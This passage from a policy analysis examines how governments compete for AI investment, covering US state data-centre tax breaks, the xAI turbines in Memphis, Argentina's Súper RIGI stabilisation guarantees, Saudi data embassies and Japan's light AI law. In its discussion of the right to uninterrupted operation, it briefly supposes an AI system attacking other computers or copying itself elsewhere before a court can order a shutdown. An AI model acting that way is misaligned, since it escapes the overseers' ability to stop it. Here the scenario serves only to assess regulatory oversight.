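### A possible US ban on building abroad

A government that hosts most of the industry can also try to stop it from leaving. Hale (2026), in *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*, reported in November that President Trump was looking to ban US firms from building AI data centres abroad. A ban would prevent other governments from competing for the most important investments. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the biggest US technology companies' spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion in 2026, out of almost $1 trillion worldwide.

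A foreign government that had cut taxes or loosened rules to attract those companies would then gain little from doing so. The federal government would have more bargaining power, because a company that is not allowed to build abroad cannot credibly threaten to. It could use that power to impose stricter oversight, or only to keep the investment.

The 50 states would still compete with one another, perhaps harder, because there would be more projects to win. The ban's effect would depend heavily on its wording. If it covered construction but not renting, a US developer could still run its models on computers that a foreign company had built. The main drawback would be delay. American grids are already short of capacity, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that not even the United States can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. They propose nearly the opposite of a ban, with democracies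 speeding up investment in one another's territory.

### Start-ups and their investors

Start-ups have few employees to move and no power station to wait for, so if rules drive any AI companies away, one might expect start-ups to leave first. The closest thing to a test of this concerns privacy law.

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the EU regulation took effect in May 2018. The number of deals in the EU fell by about a quarter relative to the United States. The comparison removes the effect of worldwide swings in investment, but it assumes that the two markets would otherwise have moved together. It also covers only the first months after the regulation took effect, when investors were least sure what the law required.

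The study also measures investment rather than relocation. The law mainly sets conditions for selling in a market, so a company that moves abroad but still sells there gains little escape from it. Some of the missing deals may reflect companies that were never founded or that raised money later. Either would worry a government that wants start-ups, but only companies that move can set off competition between governments. The study is therefore better evidence that heavy rules can reduce investment than that they drive companies abroad.

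In 2022 the German initiative appliedAI and several AI associations surveyed 113 European AI start-ups about the EU's planned AI Act. About one in six said they were considering giving up AI development or relocating outside the EU. This is weak evidence of how many would relocate. The organisers represented or worked with the companies that the law would bind, the companies knew that lawmakers would read the answers, and the law was still a draft. Considering a move also does not commit a company to moving, and the figure includes companies that were considering giving up AI instead.

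AI laws are too new for a similar before-and-after study. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Colorado postponed its AI law before it came into force. AI investment has also grown so fast nearly everywhere that a modest effect would be hard to detect. Simply comparing investment levels between places doesn't isolate the effect of their laws either. Toma (2026) notes in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty* that private AI investment in the United States is nearly ten times that in the EU, but the United States had far more venture capital before either had any AI law.

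### What developers did after threatening to leave Europe

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. That September the company announced an office in Dublin, its first in the EU, and it later added offices in other cities, including Paris and Munich. By 2025 it had signed the EU's code of practice.

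OpenAI stayed, but its threat may still have been serious. The Act changed between the threat and the final vote, and OpenAI had lobbied for changes. Altman had objected to a draft that might have treated general-purpose models such as GPT-4 as high-risk systems, and the final law gives these models a separate and mostly lighter set of duties. OpenAI might have stayed under the stricter draft too, but the episode can't settle that, because if the threat worked, OpenAI had no reason to carry it out.

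Companies have withheld products from Europe more often than they have kept staff out of it. Google launched its chatbot Bard in most of the world in May 2023 but in the EU only in July, after questions from the Irish privacy regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that handles images as well as text, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, and Apple held back its AI features for iPhones because of the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Apple released most of those features in the EU the following year.

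This is what one would expect under market-access rules, since a company that closed its Paris laboratory would still have to follow them for as long as it sold in the market. The disputes were also mostly about privacy and competition law. They show that a company may really withhold a product from a large market, at least for some months, but they are little evidence of whether a rule on AI safety would make a developer move its researchers.

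New offices, by contrast, are weak evidence that rules do not keep AI companies away. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has expanded in Europe. It announced offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025, after the first duties for general-purpose models had begun. But a company may open an office mainly to sell to customers and deal with officials nearby, while keeping its most important research in San Francisco.

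### Stable law as an attraction

Until 2026, politicians mostly discussed Europe's AI rules as a possible deterrent to developers. Then, in June, US restrictions blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model for some weeks, disrupting businesses and governments across Europe. The Trump administration had also reportedly threatened to reconsider Anthropic's government contracts after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses. According to Toma, Austria then reportedly urged the EU to explore ways to attract Anthropic to expand its presence in Europe. The proposed attraction was predictable regulation and the rule of law.

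This reasoning is plausible because a developer that spends billions of dollars on a model needs to know it can sell the product. A strict but stable rule may cost the developer less than a sudden ban from a government that had imposed few rules. Industry representatives in Georgia made a similar point about taxes. They told Justice and Shepherd that an exemption's expiry date is among its most important features because companies plan over decades. If developers value predictability enough, a government could compete for them without lowering its standards.

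So far there is only an invitation, and it has been reported second-hand. Toma, a business consultant, doubts that it could achieve much. A developer that moved its headquarters and staff to Vienna would still need advanced chips, cloud services and enormous amounts of computing power, most of which are in the United States or belong to American companies. The US government could cut off any of these. The move would change which government could inspect the laboratory, but it would not free the developer from the US government, which it had moved to escape.

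The same dependence limits what a developer could gain by moving abroad to avoid strict American rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's high-performance AI computing in 2025, while the EU hosted less than 5 per cent.

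## Tax breaks and permits for data centres

Because the United States hosts most of the world's AI computing, American states have done much of the bidding for data centres. At least 38 states offer tax incentives specifically for data centres, according to *2026 tax preference review* (Whitaker, van Moorsel and Thomas, 2026), an audit for Washington State's legislature. But in 2026, several of the most generous states began to limit or suspend these incentives, without any agreement among them.

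### What a package contains

The largest tax break for data centres is usually an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment. Ohio's sales tax is 5.75 per cent, and Licking County, which includes a large cluster of data centres at New Albany, adds 1.5 per cent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Data Centers Won Billions in Tax Breaks. Some States Are Balking*. A company with a full exemption saves $72.5 million when it buys $1 billion of servers there.

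The saving recurs because companies typically replace the equipment every three to five years. A company that spends $1 billion on equipment every five years makes four purchases in 20 years and saves $290 million. If it spends that amount every three years, it makes seven purchases and saves about $508 million.

A saving in 15 years' time is worth less to a company than the same saving today. If the company spends P every L years, the tax rate is t and the company discounts future money at a rate r, the exemption is worth

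V = tP × [1 + 1/(1+r)^L + 1/(1+r)^(2L) + …]

with one term in the brackets for each purchase. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, the four purchases at New Albany give a value of about $187 million.

These exemptions can last for decades. Amazon's 2014 agreement with Ohio could run through 2055. Ohio first estimated the cost at $77 million, but Policy Matters Ohio, a group that opposes the subsidies, thinks it could reach 20 times that amount.

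Local governments often add a property-tax abatement. In a county that taxes property at 1 per cent, a full abatement on a $1 billion building is worth $10 million a year. Some also offer land. Waterloo, Iowa, offered one developer tax breaks and a site for one dollar, as Miklian (2026) recounts in *Data Center Constructions in the United States*. Electricity terms can include a negotiated price, an early connection to the grid or a tax exemption on the power.

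A six-month delay can cost a company as much as losing its state tax breaks, so a government that issues permits quickly is giving the company something like a subsidy. This costs the government almost nothing in cash and does not appear in any budget.

Officials often sign confidentiality agreements while negotiating with companies. Companies have ordinary reasons to want secrecy, since landowners raise their prices when they learn that Google is the buyer. In Ohio, companies negotiate privately with the state's development agency, JobsOhio, and the terms become public only when a state board considers them. Even then the companies can be hard to recognise, because Amazon's agreement is under the name Vadata Inc., Meta's under Sidecat LLC and Google's under Montauk Innovations LLC.

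Virginia does not disclose which companies receive its tax exemption or how much each one saves, according to WYDaily's *Virginia Data Center Deals Lack Transparency, Watchdog Says* (2025). State law requires companies to report their jobs and purchases but permanently bars officials from publishing anything that would identify a business.

### How the offers spread

By 2010, Virginia and North Carolina had raised their offers as they competed for Apple. Ohio created its tax exemption in 2013, and Amazon took an interest the next year. Georgia passed its own in 2018 after the developer Switch lobbied so heavily that people called it the "Switch bill", according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026). Switch then built a large campus near Atlanta. Michigan passed an exemption in 2024.

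Some officials said plainly that they were competing, so states were probably not just copying one another. When Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, vetoed a repeal of the exemption in 2025, he gave competition with other states as a reason. That December, a local development official told the state board that a tax break was a "major factor" in Crusoe Energy Systems' choice of Springfield, Ohio, over sites in Minnesota, Texas, California and Wyoming. The board approved a 50 per cent exemption for ten years. Crusoe planned to invest about $444 million and create 20 jobs.

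The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, disputes that these exemptions are subsidies. It argues that servers are production equipment, like metalworking machines, and that 46 states either exempt manufacturing machinery or have no general sales tax. This is a fair point about tax design, but most states give factories the exemption automatically, while only two do so for all data centres. Virginia generally requires an investment of $150 million and 50 new jobs, which makes the exemption look more like an offer to large companies than a general rule for taxing equipment.

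### Why costs outran the forecasts

Texas expected its tax exemption for data centres to cost $130 million a year, but it cost more than $1 billion in fiscal 2025. The annual cost of Georgia's exemption rose from $10 million in 2020 to a projected $625 million, and the cost of Illinois's rose from $10 million to $370 million over four years. Virginia officials expected the state's original exemption to cost about $2.1 million in the 2009 budget year, and in 2016 they forecast a cost of $56.6 million for 2021, according to the Commonwealth Institute, a Virginia research group critical of the tax break.

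The cost of data centre tax exemptions has grown mainly because the laws set a minimum investment but usually no maximum cost. Ohio, for example, limits neither the number of agreements nor the revenue it can forgo. When companies began to buy far more servers for AI, the exemptions grew without a new vote. Some of the cost was also missed because records were poor. Virginia estimated that its exemption cost $80 million to $100 million a year until better reporting raised the estimates to between $412 million and $685 million, according to the Virginia General Assembly's *Economic Development Incentives 2024*.

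Ohio's figures differ even more. Early in 2026 the state expected to forgo $142 million in the next fiscal year. By September the Wall Street Journal was reporting that the tax break had cost more than $1.5 billion for 2025, over ten times the state's original estimate (McGeever 2026, *States Increasingly Pulling Rug Out From Under Big Tech*). Bloomberg Tax counted 19 active agreements that Ohio had valued at a combined $549 million at signing. The companies had promised 496 jobs, so even at the original estimates the tax break came to about $1.1 million per promised job.

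Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres cost the state $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025. The *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* gives a larger figure, $1.94 billion, because it includes sales tax that would have gone to cities and counties. Local governments in Virginia receive a 1 per cent sales tax, which on $33.2 billion of exempt purchases comes to about $330 million, roughly the difference between the two figures.

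Estimates of Virginia's return on its tax break differ for a similar reason. In November 2026 JLARC estimated that companies saved an average of $811.5 million a year between fiscal 2021 and 2025. The activity that the tax break attracted brought in $179.4 million a year in state taxes, or 22 cents for every dollar saved, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). Virginia's economic development agency had calculated a return of about $1.70 per dollar for investments made in fiscal 2024 and 2025.

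The agency includes local taxes, which make up $3.6 billion of the $5.3 billion in revenue it estimates over five years. It also counts revenue from every participating company, including those that would have come without the exemption. JLARC counts only state revenue from activity that the exemption attracted.

The state therefore bears most of the cost, while counties, which tax property, receive most of the revenue. A county official can reasonably welcome a data centre on which the state loses money. Conversely, a state can want the investment even though the noise disturbs people living nearby.

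### The reversal of 2026

Virginia came close to ending its tax exemption for data centres. In early 2026, 21 Democrats and seven Republicans in the state Senate voted to repeal it. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that the tax would "effectively halt investment" (Diaz and Levy, 2026, *Virginia's starting to question whether its giant tax breaks for data centers*). Richard Stuart, one of the Republican senators, did not think repeal would slow construction at all.

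The House of Delegates wanted to keep the exemption but attach conditions. Data centres would have had to remove on-site generators that emit carbon dioxide, apart from backups, by July 2027. They would also have had to install cleaner backup generators by 2031 and meet clean-energy targets ten years before the local utility, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In June the House dropped the environmental conditions from its proposal.

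The final budget kept the exemption, which runs until 2035 and for some companies until 2040 or 2050. It also introduced the tax on data centres' electricity, at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*). The tax runs for two years from July 2026 and is capped at $600 million a year, which it would reach at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. The cap is less than a third of what companies saved through the exemption in fiscal 2025. Legislators also ordered a study of the exemption, with recommendations due by 15 December 2026.

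Elsewhere, governors and legislatures mostly stopped making new commitments. *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*, a survey by the law firm Venable based on statutes and governors' announcements, covers most of the decisions in the table.

| State | Action in 2026 | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Enacted an electricity tax in June | The exemption, until at least 2035 |
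| Ohio | Governor paused new applications after the May board meeting | Existing agreements |
| Illinois | Governor paused new agreements from 1 July | Existing agreements |
| New Jersey | Legislators moved in August to eliminate $250 million in unused tax credits | $250 million already awarded to one project |
| Washington | April law ended the exemption for replacement servers and refurbishment | The exemption for new construction |
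| Georgia | Senate passed a repeal bill in March | The exemption, as of June |
| Maine | Governor vetoed a temporary limit on some large data centres in April | An advisory council, created by executive order |

McGeever reports New Jersey's decision, and Bloomberg Government reports the Georgia Senate's vote. Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, vetoed a two-year pause in 2024. The Georgia bill had apparently not become law by June 2026, when Pluribus News' *States reconsider data center tax breaks as costs soar, public opposition grows* named only Washington and Alabama as states whose governors had signed cutbacks.

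By September more than ten states had paused or cancelled exemptions, according to the Wall Street Journal's count, but more than 35 still offered some benefit. The pauses also protect companies that arrived early. For example, Amazon keeps its Ohio agreement, while a new competitor would have to pay the tax.

Washington, by contrast, cut benefits for existing buildings. A company that already has a data centre in a state is less likely to leave than a newcomer is to choose another state, so a tax break on replacement servers probably has little effect on whether it stays. Whitaker and colleagues found that companies had used the exemption for Washington's urban counties only to refurbish data centres, not to build new ones. The companies saved an estimated $42.4 million between 2023 and 2026 and reported adding 53 family-wage jobs.

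### Why the bidding slowed

Data centres became less valuable to the states hosting them, and the tax breaks became more expensive. Either change may lead a state to stop bidding without waiting for its neighbours to do the same.

States had less money to spare after federal pandemic aid ended, and the exemptions had grown so large that ending them could pay for other things. Ending a tax break when it cost $10 million would have raised little, but once it cost $625 million, ending it could fund a tax cut for voters. Georgia's senators wanted to use the revenue for income-tax cuts, while House members preferred a limit on property taxes.

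Evidence from the decade to 2024 suggests that data centres lowered residential electricity prices, although many people also blame them for higher bills. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that doubling data-centre capacity lowered a state's average residential price by 3.5 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.4 to 12.1 per cent).

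A data centre can lower the average price of electricity because much of a power bill pays for wires and power stations, and those costs can be spread over more sales. Suppose a grid costs $100 million a year to run and sells a billion kilowatt-hours, at an average of 10 cents each. If a data centre buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours and adds $15 million to the costs, the average price falls to 9.2 cents.

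Simply comparing states could mislead, because companies may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of interstate highways planned for each state in 1947 to predict where data centres would be built. Fibre-optic cables often follow those highways, and they argue that the 1947 plan affects today's power prices only through population, economic activity and the location of data centres. The statistical link between highways and data centres was rather weak, although the confidence interval allows for this. An ordinary comparison of changes within states gave a much smaller fall of about 0.3 per cent.

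The result may not hold now, because shortages of gas turbines and transformers have made new supply more expensive. Watten and colleagues warn that such limits could reverse the effect. In the PJM grid area, which includes Virginia, Ohio, New Jersey and part of Illinois, average wholesale costs rose by 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2025, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures cited by the National Taxpayers Union. Those figures do not show how much of the rise data centres caused. But politicians respond to what voters believe about their bills, so even mistaken complaints about data centres could slow the bidding.

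Local opposition probably did the most to change legislators' minds. The share of Virginia voters comfortable with a data centre in their community fell from 69 per cent in 2023 to 35 per cent in 2026, according to polling cited by the Commonwealth Institute. Matt Brass, the Georgia senator who led the repeal effort, had voted for the exemption in 2018 and lives near the site of a proposed $17 billion campus. He told Bloomberg Government that the opposition there "probably flipped me 100% on the issue."

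Miklian counted 603 moratoria and other local restrictions on data centres in 445 counties between January 2017 and October 2026. Local governments adopted 534 of them in 2026. More than half of the 445 counties had no recorded data-centre project, so officials in many of them were acting before any company had made them an offer. In November 2026, voters took the restrictive side on all 42 local ballot questions about data centres that Miklian identified. Most of the places that voted had supported Donald Trump in 2024.

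These votes weaken developers' threats to build elsewhere. A mayor who wants the tax revenue may give way to such a threat, but residents who don't want the building have no reason to mind if the developer leaves. This fits the expectation that competition does the least damage where the people harmed by a deal can vote against those who made it.

Whether restrictions stop construction is less clear. By October 2026 developers had started 16 per cent of the projects in counties that adopted a restriction within six months of the project's announcement, compared with 47 per cent of other projects. But most projects in the first group were announced in 2026 and had had little time to start. After Miklian adjusted for announcement date and size, the share started was about 8 percentage points lower in the first group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 17 points lower to 2 points higher.

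Some restrictions also exempt the project that provoked them. Birmingham, Alabama, paused new applications for large data centres in March 2026 but let two projects already in permitting continue. Where Miklian could date both the cancellation and the restriction, ten projects were cancelled before the restriction and eight after it, with six in the same month.

Confidentiality still seems to matter because it affects when residents learn of a project. Counties were most likely to adopt their first restriction in the six months after an announcement. By the time a project entered Miklian's records, local journalists had reported on it in 60 per cent of counties with at least three news outlets and 40 per cent of counties with fewer. If officials negotiate in secret until the company has bought land and obtained permits, residents can argue about the terms but may be too late to refuse the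 project. A developer that meets resistance in one county can also look for another where fewer people are paying attention.

### Two national offers

India's February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on income from cloud services they sell worldwide from data centres in India. Without the holiday, a company might fear that using an Indian data centre would let India tax profits it earned elsewhere. The company must serve Indian customers through an Indian reseller. If the data centre belongs to a related company, the tax authorities will accept a declared profit of 15 per cent of the data centre's costs without dispute.

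Brazil attached more conditions to its offer. Its Redata scheme, which the government introduced by provisional measure in September 2025, suspended federal taxes on data-centre equipment. In return, companies had to use clean or renewable power and no more than 0.05 litres of water per kilowatt-hour. They also had to reserve at least 10 per cent of their capacity for the Brazilian market and invest 2 per cent of the value of their equipment purchases in research in Brazil. A provisional measure lapses unless Congress turns it into law, so the scheme gave investors far less certainty than a promise that runs until 2047.

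Neither India's offer nor Brazil's relaxes a rule on AI safety. India's reseller requirement might help with oversight, because Indian courts would have jurisdiction over the reseller. Brazil used its tax break to obtain environmental commitments that it might otherwise have had to impose by law.

### What the packages do to oversight

The American packages do not relax AI safety rules either. Their conditions concern investment, jobs and wages, and the changes legislators debated in 2026 concerned energy, water, generators and reporting. AI developers often rent the computers they use, so a state could make a data centre's tax break conditional on safety reports from its tenants, but none of the seven states in the table did so.

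The packages affect disclosure and environmental rules. Confidentiality agreements make it harder for residents and legislators to check what officials have promised. Virginia's House dropped its generator and clean-energy conditions during budget negotiations, though competition with other states is only one possible reason. The conditions had never been in force, so Virginia lost a possible improvement rather than an existing protection.

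### The xAI turbines

The best-documented case of weak permitting for a sought-after AI site concerns air pollution at xAI's supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee. In June 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber, a business group, announced that Elon Musk's company would build the supercomputer, called Colossus, in a disused factory. City council members said they learned of the project when the public did. The chamber later set up a team to assist the company around the clock. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so xAI ran portable gas turbines without air permits.

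A large source of air pollution normally needs a permit before it starts operating. The Shelby County Health Department, which regulates air pollution in Memphis, said it had no authority over portable turbines that stayed in one place for less than 364 days. xAI described its turbines as temporary and said it was complying with the law. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the civil rights group NAACP, replied that the exemption did not cover turbines that large.

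In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. That spring the law centre photographed 35 at the site. The mayor said only 15 were running, but the centre's thermal images then showed heat from 33. In July the health department approved 15 turbines, with limits on their emissions, and xAI said it would fit them with pollution controls. Air tests that the city commissioned in June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured. The law centre objected that the tests left out ozone, a long-standing problem in Memphis.

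For its second Memphis data centre, xAI installed turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Mississippi's environmental regulator also treated them as temporary and let them run without air permits. In January 2026 the state's governor announced that xAI would invest more than $20 billion in Southaven and receive exemptions from sales, income and franchise taxes. That month the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule rejecting the argument that large turbines do not need permits if they are portable. The NAACP gave notice in February that it intended to sue, and in March Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines.

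xAI gained time in both states, but this does not prove that officials relaxed the rules to compete with another place. They may have read an unclear exemption as they would have for any company. The most useful evidence would be how they treated ordinary factories with similar turbines. The case does show that a company can start polluting before the permit process and its public hearing begin.

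Relying on local voters also has limits. The people who live closest to the Memphis site, in mostly Black neighbourhoods that already had a lot of industry, are a small part of the city's electorate, while the tax revenue benefits the whole city. Exhaust from Southaven can also drift into Tennessee, where residents cannot vote for Mississippi's governor.

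## Promises of light AI regulation and guarantees that bind later governments

Lenient enforcement is worth little to an investor who plans for 30 years, because an official who lets a company run turbines without a permit can demand one the following month. Some governments therefore also make promises about future law. A politician's statement is the weakest form, because the next government can ignore it. A legal guarantee can last much longer if foreign arbitrators will enforce it. Argentina's president has promised light AI regulation and is asking Congress for a legal guarantee.

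### Argentina's offer

Milei's pledge not to regulate AI gives investors no legal right. In 2008, arbitrators ruling on the US insurer Continental Casualty's claim against Argentina over its financial crisis wrote that "political statements have the least legal value". Milei's current term ends in December 2027, while a data centre can run for decades.

ABC News reports that Milei has also proposed "nonhuman corporations" run entirely by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. A corporation can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name, whoever runs it, but regulators usually depend on being able to question its directors and sometimes fine or prosecute them. A company without human directors could still lose its money in court, but there would be no director who could lose a career or be imprisoned. The proposal could also revive the competition over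 company charters. An AI-run company registered in Buenos Aires might do business online in countries that do not allow such companies, unless those countries refused to recognise it.

Argentina's guarantee for investors is in a bill called the Súper RIGI, named after the RIGI, an incentive scheme for large investments that the country adopted in 2024. In its message to Congress, *Ley Régimen de Incentivo para Grandes Inversiones en Nuevas Industrias* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional), the government says the bill is meant to attract large projects through incentives, legal security and stable rules.

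The bill covers projects of at least $1 billion in activities that Argentina does not yet have, or has only on an experimental scale. *Súper RIGI* (2026), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists AI and data centres among the target sectors. Companies would pay 15 per cent income tax on approved projects. ABC News gives the normal rate as 25 per cent, but DLA Piper gives the standard rate as 35 per cent and the rate under the 2024 scheme as 25 per cent. On a yearly profit of $200 million, a company would pay $30 million, compared with $70 million at 35 per cent or $50 million at 25 per cent. It would also pay no duty on imported equipment, including computers.

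National incentives would apply only in provinces that join the scheme. To join, a province has to cap its turnover tax at 0.5 per cent, exempt the projects from stamp tax and give up royalties. Developers can choose which province to build a data centre in, unlike a copper mine, so DLA Piper expects the provinces to compete for these projects by offering extra incentives.

The lower house passed the bill on 24 June 2026 by 130 votes to 107, with seven abstentions (La Arena, *El Senado debatirá la próxima semana el Súper RIGI*, 2026). It then stalled in the Senate, where on 2 September it was two signatures short in each of the three committees that had to approve it (Sieira, *El Súper RIGI vuelve a trabarse en el Senado*, 2026). Senators from allied parties wanted a 15 per cent preference for Argentine suppliers. The government had already agreed that large data centres must have their own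 electrical substations (M24Digital, *Super-RIGI*, 2026). If the Senate changes the text, the bill goes back to the lower house. At the end of November, Milei put the bill on the agenda for a special session of Congress in December (Política Argentina, *Javier Milei oficializó la convocatoria a sesiones extraordinarias en el Congreso*, 2026).

The senators' reported demands concerned suppliers and the electricity grid, which are local matters that a host government has good reason to bargain hard over. The absence of AI safety from these demands is what one would expect if most of the harm from an AI accident would fall on other countries.

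Companies have shown interest but built little. Visitor logs obtained by the Associated Press show that Milei or his aides met the investor Peter Thiel and representatives of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In October 2025 OpenAI and an Argentine company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia that could cost up to $25 billion. The projects named in DLA Piper's account of those filed or announced under RIGI by May 2026 are mostly mines, oil fields, pipelines and power plants, and none is a data centre. A Polish company, Green Capital, plans a $3 billion data centre in Patagonia but had no customer in November 2026, while the power company Pampa Energía was looking for developers to build one near its gas supply.

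ABC News says Argentina lags behind its neighbours as a data-centre hub. Brazil and Chile have larger data-centre industries, and both have drafted binding AI laws. This suggests that promising not to regulate AI does little to attract data centres, although such laws hardly affect data-centre owners. The investors quoted also gave other reasons for their interest in Argentina. Green Capital's head of international development pointed to fights over the grid in crowded parts of Europe and the United States, and said Patagonia came out ahead on every criterion.

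### How a stabilisation clause works

A government that wants a large investment has a strong incentive to offer low taxes before the company builds. Once the company has spent $1 billion on a building it cannot move, that government or its successor may be tempted to raise them. A company that foresees this may not build at all. Investors have more reason than usual to distrust such promises in Argentina because of its record of economic crises.

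A stabilisation clause is a legal promise that specified laws will not get worse for an investor over a fixed period. It is meant to deter governments from changing those laws by making the change expensive. The Súper RIGI would include such a clause.

1. The investor sets up a separate company that does nothing except run the project. That company applies to the government with an investment plan.
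2. Officials have 90 working days to decide. If they approve, the rates and rules of that day apply to the project for 30 years.
3. Suppose that ten years later Congress raises the tax on data centres from 15 to 35 per cent. The project keeps paying 15. On a profit of $200 million it saves $40 million a year, or $800 million over the 20 years that remain. If Congress lowers taxes, the project gets the lower rate.
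4. If the tax agency demands the higher amount, the company may refuse to pay the difference. When Congress has changed the law, the agency has to prove that the project's tax burden has not risen.
5. If they still disagree, the company can take the government to arbitration.

Investor arbitration replaces the host country's courts with a panel that the parties help to choose. Under the bill that Argentina's government sent to Congress, the two sides would first negotiate for 60 days. The company could then choose among three arbitration bodies, including the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, without first going to Argentina's courts or agencies. The panel would have three members, none from Argentina or from the home country of a shareholder that controls the project, and its legal seat would be outside Argentina.

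Arbitrators normally award money rather than strike down the law. Congress could therefore still raise the tax, but Argentina would have to compensate the company. If the government refused to pay, the company could ask courts in other countries to seize Argentina's commercial property there, which can take years. Argentina refused to pay several awards arising from its 2001–02 crisis, then settled five of them at a discount in 2013.

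### What a later AI law could still do

The thirty-year guarantee of stability covers only tax, customs, social security and currency rules in the version of the bill that lower-house committees approved in June 2026, printed in Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Orden del Día Nº 149* (2026). A later Congress could therefore pass an AI safety law that also applied to existing projects, though other clauses would hinder some measures. The table gives a plausible reading of that version, which the Senate may still change.

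| Later measure | Clause it would meet | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report serious AI incidents | None of the four stabilised fields | Applies to the project |
| Inspection of the data centre | None of the four, if work continues | Applies to the project |
| Levy on large data centres to pay for AI inspectors | Tax stability | The project does not pay |
| Ban on renting computers to a particular foreign developer | Freedom to export what the project produces | Open to dispute |
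| Order from a ministry to shut down at once | Right to uninterrupted operation | Needs a court order first |

The bill would let the project export its products without any restriction. If computing sold to a customer in California counts as a product, a rule about which customers the data centre may serve could break that promise. Arbitrators would have to decide the dispute, and the government could argue to them that a safety rule is not a trade restriction, since a neighbouring article refers to restrictions "of an economic character".

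The promise of uninterrupted operation affects oversight most directly. It gives the project the right to keep running unless a court orders it to stop, which the court can do only after the company has had a chance to defend itself. A delay of a few days may be acceptable when a factory is polluting a river. But a data centre might need to be shut down because an AI system is attacking other computers or copying itself elsewhere, and the system could finish before the hearing.

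A later Congress could create an emergency court that hears the operator within an hour, but it would have more trouble letting officials act without a judge. The bill treats the rights it grants as acquired rights, similar to property, which later laws are not allowed to affect. On that reading, a company could claim compensation if a new AI law took away its right to a hearing, even though AI safety is not among the four stabilised fields.

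Argentina could also face claims under its investment treaties, because the bill would treat the project's rights as protected investments. A general safety law, applied equally to everyone, would have a good chance of surviving such a claim. In 2016 arbitrators rejected Philip Morris's claim against Uruguay over larger health warnings on cigarette packets, partly because Uruguay had never promised to leave its tobacco rules alone. But a government may delay or drop a rule before any ruling. New Zealand announced in 2013 that it might wait for the result of a similar case against Australia before bringing its own plain-packaging law into force. A new AI regulator with a small budget would have at least as much reason to avoid a lawsuit.

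The committee text requires a sworn statement, based on a technical study, that a project will not endanger natural resources or the local supply of power and water. Officials may reject a project that would do substantial harm to the surrounding area, and the company still needs its ordinary environmental permits. These requirements would give the government some information before construction. But the incentives would not oblige companies to disclose their energy and water use, and neighbours need regular public figures on what a data centre uses after it opens.

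Argentine legislators have also proposed adding environmental, health and human-rights standards to the older scheme in a lower-house bill, the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Ley modificatoria del Régimen de Incentivo para Grandes Inversiones (RIGI)*.

### Data embassies

A stabilisation clause limits how the host country can change its own law, while a data embassy agreement lets another country's law govern data stored on computers in the host's territory. Estonia set up the first data embassy in Luxembourg, under an agreement signed in 2017, to keep copies of essential government records safe from an invasion or cyberattack at home. Luxembourg promised not to enter the premises without Estonia's permission, much as it would for an embassy building.

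Saudi Arabia has proposed offering this kind of arrangement to companies. Its communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 and took comments until May. The draft describes three kinds of hub. A "private hub" would hold a foreign government's own data, as in Estonia's case. An "extended hub" would let a company run a data centre under a foreign country's law, if that country and Saudi Arabia agreed. In a "virtual hub", a cloud company would store its customers' data under the law of a foreign state that Saudi Arabia had approved. Investors cannot rely on a draft, and even if it became law, the first two kinds of hub would still depend on agreements with other countries.

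The main attraction is legal familiarity. A European bank may hesitate to store customer records where Saudi officials could demand them, and would worry less if only its own country's courts could. The draft is plainly meant to attract foreign computing, since the hubs exist to serve foreigners.

Whether a data embassy weakens the oversight of AI depends on which foreign law governs it. If an extended hub operated under the law of an EU country, a developer there might have more duties than under Saudi law. If it operated under US law, no federal statute would require the developer to report on the safety of its models. In both cases, the government whose law applied would have no inspectors nearby, and Saudi officials, who would be close enough to inspect the building, would have given up much of their authority to do so.

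### Light rules without guarantees

Most governments that regulate AI lightly make no promise about what their successors will do, so a new parliament can change the rules without paying compensation. It is harder to determine whether these governments chose light rules to attract companies.

Japan's AI Promotion Act took full effect in September 2025. It requires companies to try to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate harmful uses and give advice, but it contains no fines. The government argued that Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI, that many people were anxious about the technology, and that existing laws could deal with most offences. It wanted Japan to become "the world's most AI-friendly country", a goal the governing party had put in the title of a 2024 white paper. These statements show that the government wanted more AI activity in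 Japan, but it is an inference that the law would have been stricter without competition from other countries, because the government's stated worry was as much about slow adoption by Japanese companies as about foreign companies going elsewhere.

Japan's offer in 2018 was probably more attractive. It changed its copyright law to let developers copy protected works for machine learning in most cases. The exception applies to copying done in Japan, so developers gain by training there.

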